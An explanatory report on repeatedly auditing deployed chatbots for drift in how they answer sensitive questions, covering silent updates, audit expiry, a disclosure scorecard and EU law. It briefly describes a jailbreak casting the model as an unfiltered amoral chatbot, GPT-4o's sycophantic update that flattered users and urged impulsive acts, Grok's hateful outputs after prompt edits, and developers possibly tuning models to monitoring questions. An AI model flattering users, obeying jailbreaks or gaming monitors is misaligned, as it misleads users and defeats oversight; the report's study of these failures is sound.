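# Continuous Monitoring of How Deployed AI Models Handle Sensitive Topics

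## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model over time?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) run on such models. A *deployed model* is the model as people use it, together with the instructions, filters and tools the company has put around it. Companies change these services often, so someone who asks a chatbot about an election, a war or suicide in March may get a different answer in April, even if the product's name and appearance are the same.

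Researchers usually study these systems through an *audit*, a structured test in which outsiders send a system chosen inputs and examine the outputs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a paper on bias tests of commercial models, adds that an audit compares the outputs with a standard for what they should be. Most audits happen once. *Longitudinal monitoring* repeats the same test on the same service on a schedule and keeps a record of the results. The test is a fixed set of questions, called a *question panel*, and the monitor looks for *drift*, any change over time in how the service answers the same input.

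### One question and the layers behind its answer

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) use the example of a voter who asks, "Am I eligible to vote in my state's primary election?" They warn that an AI model's answer may differ from the one the same person would have received a week or a month earlier. A primary is a vote to pick a party's candidate. Some states admit only registered party members and others admit any registered voter, so the question has a correct answer, but it depends on where the person lives, how they registered and the date.

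Suppose a voter in Arizona types that question into a chatbot. The question then goes through roughly the following steps, though their order varies between services.

The service first collects text to give the model. Part of it may be *user memory*, information stored from the person's earlier chats, such as their home state or a preference for short answers. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and most of its large competitors followed. If the stored notes mention Arizona, the voter may get Arizona's rules right away, while someone with no stored notes would get a general answer or a follow-up question. Each new chat can add to the notes, so this layer changes even when the company does nothing.

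The service also adds the *system prompt*, which gives the model the developer's standing instructions before the user's first message. A developer could use it to supply today's date or to tell the model to send voters to official election sites. The developer can edit the prompt without retraining the model. According to Metaxa and Engler, companies are inconsistent about disclosing these edits.

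A *safety filter*, often a separate program, scans the user's question and the model's answer and can block either one. Google at first restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. A user who encounters such a restriction cannot tell whether it comes from a filter, the system prompt or the model itself.

Some services keep several models behind one chat window and *route* each question to one of them, for instance a cheap, fast model for easy questions and a slower one for hard ones. If the developer changes which questions count as hard, a different model may answer our voter. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers let outsiders see and found that none reported which route a request had taken.

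The model itself has *weights*, the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. They hold whatever the model has retained from its training text. That text ends at some date, so the model can miss later changes to election rules. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary from August 4 to July 21. That June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, and Meta's Muse Spark still gave the old date (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Developers change the weights when they train a model further or store the numbers at lower precision to save money.

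Finally, a *search tool* can fetch current web pages for the model to use. Search matters a great deal here. In the June test, some answers to ordinary voter questions cited no source, probably because the model had not searched, and only about a third of those answers were complete. Search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Muse Spark had it switched on and could have taken its August date from an old page. This layer can also change while the product keeps the same name. In an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now had live voting data from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles registration rules and deadlines with election officials.

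Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three groups: changes to the model, changes to the system around it (prompts, filters, search, routing), and differences between the ways people access it, such as through an app or a developer service. They point out that current AI rules mostly apply to the model, while many of the changes happen in the system around it.

### Names, versions and silent updates

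Most monitors query a model through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send questions to another, because this is quick and easy to automate. But the API may lack the system prompt, filters and election safeguards that shape what a voter reads in the developer's consumer app, as de la Fuente and colleagues warn about their own results. They queried five of their six chatbots through APIs. Meta offered no comparable access, so analysts typed in every question by hand.

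An API request has to name a model, either by snapshot or by alias. A *snapshot* is one fixed version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias* is a name whose underlying version can change. The model behind deepseek-chat, an alias from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anyone who repeats a test under an alias may therefore be testing a new model without knowing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

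Facchini separates *product drift*, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, from *version drift*, where the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new filters or default settings. Asking for a snapshot guards against the model being replaced but does little about new filters. People who use the chatbot app can't choose a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven developers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot was serving the chatbot.

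A *silent update* is a change that materially affects a model's behaviour and that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and date. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. Drift is a broader term that also covers changes the developer announced and changes nobody at the company made, such as when a county election office rewrites a page that the model's search tool reads.

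One kind of drift is a change in how a model refuses requests. A *refusal* is an answer that declines all or part of a request, either openly ("I can't help with that") or by substituting something else for what the user asked for without saying so. For *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers at the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works with state officials, put voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds, in late 2025 and early 2026. They came across a possible example of the second kind of refusal. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Google's service switched in February, between the rounds, from written summaries to bare links when someone asked about elections in a private browsing window. This may not have looked like a refusal to users. A single round of testing would have missed the change because it would have recorded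 only the summaries or only the links.

### What makes a topic sensitive, and how many people ask

In this report, a topic is sensitive when an error or a slant can harm a person or sway public debate, and when people disagree about the right answer. Suicide, abortion, immigration and war are clear examples.

The voter's question fits the harm condition better than the disagreement one, because a wrong deadline can keep someone's vote from being counted. In the June test, every chatbot except Gemini gave an outdated rule for how long Arizona voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. They said five business days, but the current rule allows five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could easily have been too late. The law sets the deadline, but people can still disagree about whether a chatbot should state it or just send the voter to the state's website. Google's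 switch suggests that even one company can take both views within a few months.

There is more disagreement about contested policy. Anthropic says it aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI emphasizes objectivity, and Meta has said it wants its models to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Metaxa and Engler argue that the trade-off between neutrality and accuracy has no objective answer, and they cite research in which training models to be truthful produced a left-leaning bias. They also review evidence that models' answers can influence readers. In one series of experiments, political messages written by models persuaded people about as well as messages written by ordinary humans. Another project tested nineteen models on more than 700 political issues and found that further training and different prompting made them markedly more persuasive but also less accurate. A developer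 can change both the training and the prompting without changing the model's name.

How many people this touches depends heavily on how the pollster words the question. Metaxa and Engler cite these figures:

- 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election.
- 46 percent of Americans in a March 2026 poll used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39 percent had used it to understand politics at least rarely.
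- 39 percent of US voters in a February 2026 poll were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.
- Language models account for 2.9 percent of all the time people spend online.

Narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterm elections. In that survey, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com noted in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 40 percent of that group had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. So about 3 percent of adults had asked the kind of question our Arizona voter asks.

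Some of the gap comes from what each poll counts as use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) describes another Pew survey, in which 15 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025. Including people who answered "rarely" raises the share to 35 percent. A question about "AI" can also cover the summaries above search results, which people read without opening a chatbot. The 8 percent is probably the best guide to real behaviour in a campaign, because it records what people said they were doing shortly before a vote, not what they thought they might do. It still comes to roughly 20 million people.

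### The case for asking again and again

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits can't keep up with language models because the models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized (DEEP).

*Dynamic* means that answers change even between announced updates. Models choose their words with a degree of randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Other changes come from updates to the web pages that models consult, or from adjustments that the company has not announced. A monitor has to tell these causes apart, which is difficult.

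*Ephemeral* means that the answers disappear. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, are gone when the user closes the page, and so are ChatGPT conversations with people who haven't logged in. Subscribers may have a history, but the company holds it. A researcher can't re-create an old answer by asking again, because that would take the weights, system prompt, filter and routing of that day, plus the web pages as they stood. Developers also withdraw old models. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it only until September. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a researcher can keep a copy and run it years later, but without the service that once surrounded it. Even the developer's own logs contain answers only to questions that somebody happened to ask. A county official can find out in November what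 chatbots were telling voters in June only if someone asked the questions in June and saved the replies. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) did this during the 2024 US election campaign.

*Embedded* means that people use the model inside other software, which may change its output. Microsoft's cloud service, for example, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. A phone may also run a smaller, weaker model than a website under the same brand.

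*Personalized* refers to memory and everything else a service stores about its user. To account for personalization, States United tested Google both in private browsing and from accounts with a history of visiting election-skeptical websites.

Two of these four points, that the answers are dynamic and ephemeral, are the reasons to test on a schedule and store the results. The other two, that models are embedded and personalized, are as much a problem for a monitor as for a one-off audit. They are reasons to test more products and more kinds of account, and to have less confidence in a monitor that sends every question through an API with no user history, since hardly any voter uses a chatbot that way.

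### Who does the monitoring

Outsiders such as universities, nonprofits and journalists see only a model's inputs and outputs. They can detect that its answers on abortion changed in a given week, but they usually can't tell why. However, they choose their own questions and can publish whatever they find. AI Watchman, a weekly monitor that Metaxa and Engler help run, is an example of outside monitoring.

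A business customer that builds a hiring tool on a provider's model has to answer for the tool's decisions, but the provider decides when the model changes. Facchini concludes that such companies need to check the model continuously. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically holding back a model update until it passes the customer's own tests, which can work only while the provider keeps the old version running. These checks cover one firm's product, and the firm has little reason to publish the results.

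Developers know what they changed and when, and they can test a change before any user sees it. Several test for political slant, and Anthropic has released its automated test for even-handedness so that others can run it. But developers also choose the standard their models are tested against, and an answer that treats both sides with equal courtesy but gets the facts wrong would pass a test for even-handedness.

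Organizations that monitor how newspapers and broadcasters cover sensitive subjects have been doing much the same task for longer, and their record gives some idea of whether repeated measurement changes the coverage. The comparison has an important weakness, which is that researchers can measure a newspaper's old issues years later but can measure a chatbot's past answers only if someone recorded them at the time.

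## How quickly does a one-off audit go out of date?

How often a monitor has to run depends on how long a test result stays true. So far, results have stayed true for anywhere from a few hours to more than a year, depending on what the test measured.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots, so the researchers could send them identical questions.

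One set consisted of 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly, and the researchers judged every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2 to 8 percent, though the difference is only six questions. The average length of GPT-4's replies also fell, from more than 600 characters to about 140. In one example, the March version explained in a paragraph why it wouldn't help, while the June version only apologized.

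The researchers then put the same questions inside a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. This one told the model to play an amoral chatbot with no filter. GPT-4 answered 78 percent of the questions in March and 31 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. Anyone relying on a March audit in June would have thought GPT-4 much easier to jailbreak than it was.

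The change on opinion questions was larger. Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 percent in March to 22.1 percent in June. On a question about America's future importance in the world, the March version picked an option and the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost everything, but 27 percent of its answers differed between the two versions. Chance accounts for only a small part of this. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8 percent of the March answers and 7.0 percent of the June answers changed.

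### Lost ability or changed habits?

The paper went viral for a different finding, which was that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. Many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four versions did the division needed to check, so GPT-4 had changed its default answer rather than lost an ability.

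They attribute this to how developers build the models. A model gets its abilities from *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage of training. Its behaviour depends heavily on *fine-tuning*, a cheaper later stage that developers repeat regularly. Abilities should therefore stay much the same between updates, while behaviour can change a lot.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added composite numbers to the test. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a workshop version, reports that GPT-4's accuracy still fell sharply, from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, which is about what guessing would produce. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included numbers like 4323, which is easy to divide by 3. This probably helps explain why the March version did well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly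 on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Two other additions to the revised paper are consistent with a change in GPT-4's behavior. On a counting problem with an instruction to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent between versions. Without the instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27 to 32 percent, so the loss came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction. The second addition revisited the original programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had dropped from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, 70 percent of the programs worked.

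The objection hardly affects the results on sensitive questions and opinion polls, because refusing is a behaviour rather than an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of ability. For example, a model's ability to give a better answer doesn't help someone who asks about suicide and gets a one-line apology.

### The same audit, a year later

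Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Facchini went back to the same model names a year later to find out what happens to an audit after somebody has relied on it.

The audit put language models in the role of a venture capital investor. Each request contained a pitch for a startup with an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of its founder. The model had to decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Names signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 combinations, and each model judged each combination 25 times.

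Facchini ran the audit on September 14 in both 2025 and 2026, then ran it again on October 18 and 19, 2026, with five extra pitches. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Three of the four models from the first round were gone within nine months. On May 14, 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its dated name, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027.

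GPT-4.1 had changed too. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities an average of about €17,000 more than other founders, and a year later about €13,000 more. Facchini mainly reports such gaps as *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts vary. On that scale, the gap between elite-university and other founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The gap favoring founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

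The audit used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini allowed for that, none of these individual changes was clearly larger than chance. As a group, however, the audit's nine effects had changed by an amount that would occur about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed in the model's underlying behavior. The repeat five weeks later gave an elite premium of 0.38, almost the same as in September, which makes it less likely that the model's results vary widely from one run to the next.

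The prompts were identical to the last byte, so the difference must have come from OpenAI's side or from chance. Facchini favors version drift, in which OpenAI delivers the same model differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter an unchanged model's output. Facchini can't rule out product drift, in which OpenAI swaps the model itself, because the 2025 records don't include the label that identifies which model produced each reply.

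Other cases are easier to classify. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which is product drift. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift.

A company that loses a model will usually move to its successor, so Facchini tested the successors as well. DeepSeek's newer model still favoured elite founders, but their advantage in the likelihood of getting funding grew from 7 percentage points to 33. Among founders who did get money, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds. Mejia and Parker's 2021 study of ride-hailing, which Facchini cites, found a similar shift. After the apps changed what drivers could see about a request, discrimination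 showed up in cancellations instead of acceptances.

Whether the elite premium grew or shrank in Mistral's successor model depends on the unit. In euros it fell slightly, from about €24,000 to €20,000, but Cohen's d, which measures the gap relative to the spread of the amounts, more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less.

### The bias outlasted the models

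The 2025 audit was still of some use 13 months later, because language models still favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini ran the original pitch 16 times in all, on models from five developers, and founders from elite universities got more money every time. In October 2026, six models each judged six different pitches, and the premium for elite universities was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

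Facchini tries to explain why the bias lasted when the measurements did not with a theory of *evidence anchoring*. How long an audit stays useful depends on whether the property it measured is specific to one model, and on who controls changes to the model. A finding about a flaw in one model can stop applying when that model is replaced, but a bias shared by a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar text, can survive the replacement. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when its audit expires, while the provider decides for a firm that rents a model through an API.

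On this account, the elite premium is a property of the class of models, but the audit measured it in particular models that their providers controlled. Facchini calls such evidence misanchored. One remedy is to test a property across many models and their successors and draw conclusions only about the group. The other is to require providers to keep versions stable and identify the model in every reply, so that a firm knows which model its audit describes.

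The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrower than the result of 16 out of 16 suggests. Facchini chose the elite premium as a test case because it was large and present in all the models, so it was a good candidate to persist. The study therefore can't show what share of biases last, and GPT-4.1's premium for French names apparently didn't last. Facchini also worked out most of the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds. The audit covers only one of the theory's four combinations, a bias shared by the class in models that a provider controls.

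The *size* of the premium differed between pitches even on a single day. In the October round, it varied with the startup's industry by a factor of 1.6 for Claude and 2.7 for Mistral's model. Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of this variation could be change during the run. Either way, an auditor who reported one number from one pitch would have given a false impression of precision, even before the provider changed anything.

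### Changes that lasted days or hours

Facchini's rounds were at least five weeks apart, so a change could have come and gone between them. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have both described such short-lived changes.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500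 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A monitor that ran every Wednesday would have tested the old version on both April 23 and April 30 and recorded no change.

Testing more often would have helped only if the panel included questions that tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update. OpenAI later blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, about one every ten weeks.

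Grok changed even faster. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone altered the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including to people who had asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. xAI acknowledged that whoever made the change had got around its review process, and promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

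Less than two months later it happened again. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated some code and accidentally gave the same account a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). After running experiments on the instructions, xAI blamed a few lines, including one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so he called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate.

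On July 15, xAI explained in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that its new Grok 4 model had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Grok's earlier answers were now part of the web content that shaped its later ones, and xAI edited the prompts again.

A weekly monitor would very likely have missed both incidents, and a daily one could easily have missed the one in May. The faulty instructions applied to Grok's account on X, so a monitor that queried Grok through an API might have found nothing wrong however often it ran. The public caught these failures because so many people were using the product and the answers were so bizarre. Users are much less likely to notice that a chatbot has begun refusing an additional one in ten abortion questions.

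### Which findings expire first

How long a finding lasts seems to depend mostly on what a developer would have to change to overturn it. A company can edit a system prompt or filter in minutes, so findings about tone, refusals or a model's treatment of one subject can be wrong by the next day. These findings need an exact date and the name of the product. Fine-tuning takes longer but happens regularly, and it can also change refusals. It may have done so with GPT-4 in 2023, although Chen and colleagues suspected that a stronger safety layer was the cause.

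The effect sizes and rankings an audit measures may go out of date within weeks or months. In Facchini's audit, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. The rise moved it past DeepSeek's model, which had the largest premium in September. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, so the change could be noise, but a published ranking would still have been out of date.

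A bias that many models share can keep the same direction for a year or more. The best evidence is Facchini's elite premium. Y. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) provide some further support. They tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases known from research on managers, and according to Facchini's summary, the results were largely consistent between an early and a late version.

But the direction of a finding can also reverse. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour flipped within two months. One possible reason for the difference is that developers work hard on how their models treat people in long conversations, while probably few have tried to remove a preference for Harvard graduates. If that is right, findings about suicide, elections or immigration should go out of date sooner than Facchini's main result, because companies deliberately adjust their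 models on these subjects.

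## What are outsiders told when a developer changes a model?

Developers publish a lot about new models but very little about changes to the models people already use. If they announced every change to how their models handle suicide, elections or immigration, a monitor would know when to run its tests, and anyone reading an old audit would know whether it still applied. None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States clearly requires a company to tell the public when its chatbot starts answering questions about abortion differently.

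### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures what AI companies disclose about changes after a model's release. It covers nine developers with public APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions include whether customers can request an exact version that will not change, whether the developer's *changelog* (its public list of updates) describes changes in behaviour, and how much notice the developer gives before withdrawing a model. Four further questions apply to seven services that host models, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI.

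The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Two of the questions are about consumer chatbots and don't apply to Cohere, so its score of 22 out of 35 is a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

The answers to individual questions are more useful to a monitor than the totals. All nine developers put a version or date in their API model names, but only five document that a customer can keep using a fixed version. Eight publish changelogs, which mostly cover new models and prices. Only two flag changes that affect safety, such as a change in what a model refuses. Three or four document how an existing model's behaviour has changed (the paper's text and its count disagree).

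One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more reliable than the ranking. Meta's score may be low partly because its API had a waiting list during some of the study. The Scorecard also measures only what a company makes public, so a developer could track every change carefully and still score badly.

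### Matching a safety report to a model

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, and six compare new versions with old ones, so the low scores don't mean that developers skip safety testing. But outsiders have trouble connecting those results to the model the public is using.

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI published a forty-page *system card*, a report on the model's tests and risks, with safety scores for several variants under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Each name refers to a family of models, and the model behind it can change. API customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the system card which snapshot produced the scores. Suppose an auditor repeats the tests on gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gets a worse result. The model may have become less safe since OpenAI tested it, or OpenAI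 may have tested a different snapshot, and the auditor can't find out which.

The auditor can't work out which rules applied, either. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and are not linked to particular model versions. The same is true of all nine developers.

Naming the snapshot in the safety report would partly solve the problem, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model customers get.

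Even with a named snapshot, outsiders have to trust the developer, which supplies the model name returned with each API reply. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones it tested. This zero out of nine depends on a strict standard. As worded in the Scorecard's appendix, the question is only whether public information can connect an API model to a published evaluation, and Anthropic arguably passes. It scores zero because Abraham and Bucknall also require proof that the API model is identical to the one evaluated.

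Outsiders know even less about the chatbot apps that most people use, because developers don't disclose which snapshot an app is running. Of the seven developers with both an app and an API, only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its developer changelog. For *Test Before You Deploy*, researchers tested Claude models through Anthropic's website, where they could record only the visible model name and the time. When asked for a database function, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed all their tests one day and code that failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could have been chance.

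The same paper cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of requests. The model's API name stayed the same throughout. Anthropic explained the bugs afterwards, which helps people interpret old results but would not have helped a monitor who saw strange answers at the time.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat is a milder case. It covered ten releases in nineteen months, and DeepSeek kept the name unchanged so that customers' existing software would keep working. But DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so a careful user could have worked out when the model changed. Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. With the others, a monitor that relies on an alias may have to infer a switch from the model's answers.

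### Replicate and Together AI disclose more

Two hosting companies already publish information that the large developers leave out. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a *content hash*, a string of characters computed from the version's files. If anyone changes the files, the string changes. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a researcher who saved the hash with last year's answers can ask the same version the same questions again.

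Running a model at lower numerical precision can change its answers. Together AI states the precision it uses for each model, and says it runs OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq hosts the same model without stating the precision. If the two services gave different answers about a war, a researcher couldn't tell whether precision was the reason.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could disclose more and choose not to. They are clearly right about precision, which a developer can state in one line of documentation. Hashes would help less with a closed chatbot. Outsiders can't compute the hash because they don't have the model's files, and a hash of the model wouldn't reveal a change to the filter or to the web pages the chatbot searches. But a developer that published hashes for the model, prompt and filter would be making a specific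 claim that an employee or regulator could check.

### Terms that restrict testing

Outside testing could make up for some of this missing information, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that may restrict it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The three developers not in this group are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, two of which have the lowest disclosure scores. Together AI also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it is the only host that states its precision.

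The count of six probably overstates the danger to a public-interest monitor, because a university that asks a chatbot about abortion every week isn't building a rival product. In the one case that Abraham and Bucknall describe, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

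Still, the uncertainty is a bigger problem for a monitor than for a one-off auditor. An auditor who loses access after the test already has the data, but a monitor would have a permanent gap in its record.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. A developer that knew about a test in advance could give the tester's account special treatment, so it would be safer to require notice only after the tester has collected the model's answers.

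### A proposal for when to disclose

Existing rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

A *capability trigger* would require the developer to repeat the full safety evaluation when an update moves a model's benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly changes what it refuses on a fixed set of safety questions, or gives it a dangerous new ability. A *drift trigger* would require the developer to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. A *component trigger* would require the developer to log, within a fixed period, any edit to a part of the system around the model, such as its system prompt, filter, search tool or routing, even if the developer expects no effect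 on the answers.

Suppose a developer adjusts a filter and its chatbot begins refusing an additional one in ten questions about abortion. The component trigger would apply immediately. The capability trigger might not, depending on how many abortion questions were in the fixed set and where the limit was. Abraham and Bucknall do not set the limits, because doing so means deciding which behaviours matter most.

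Abraham and Bucknall also object that, under their own proposal, developers would tune their models to the reference questions. A company could keep its model's answers to those questions steady while other answers changed. They suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. If the questions rotate, nobody can compare this year's answers with last year's.

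The component trigger avoids this objection because it depends on an edit rather than a test score. It would have covered the prompt changes behind Grok's outbursts in 2025, but not the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, because that update changed the model itself. The other two triggers would have caught the GPT-4o update only if the reference questions tested for flattery. The component trigger also relies on developers to log their edits honestly, and a company that adjusts its prompts every few days could produce a log so long that nobody reads it.

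Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the triggers because they would add costs and make it harder to change a model quickly. They point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to disclose and re-evaluate certain changes. The proposal works best for models that a company runs on its own servers. Once people can download and modify a model, no single company could report every change.

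### European law

No law has adopted these triggers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that adjusted its filter on abortion questions would probably not have to announce the change.

The act's rules on *post-market monitoring* look the most relevant. Under *Article 72* in the European Commission's text of the act, a provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, which the act defines mostly by their intended use. It is also meant to check that a system still meets the act's high-risk requirements, which don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as elections, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

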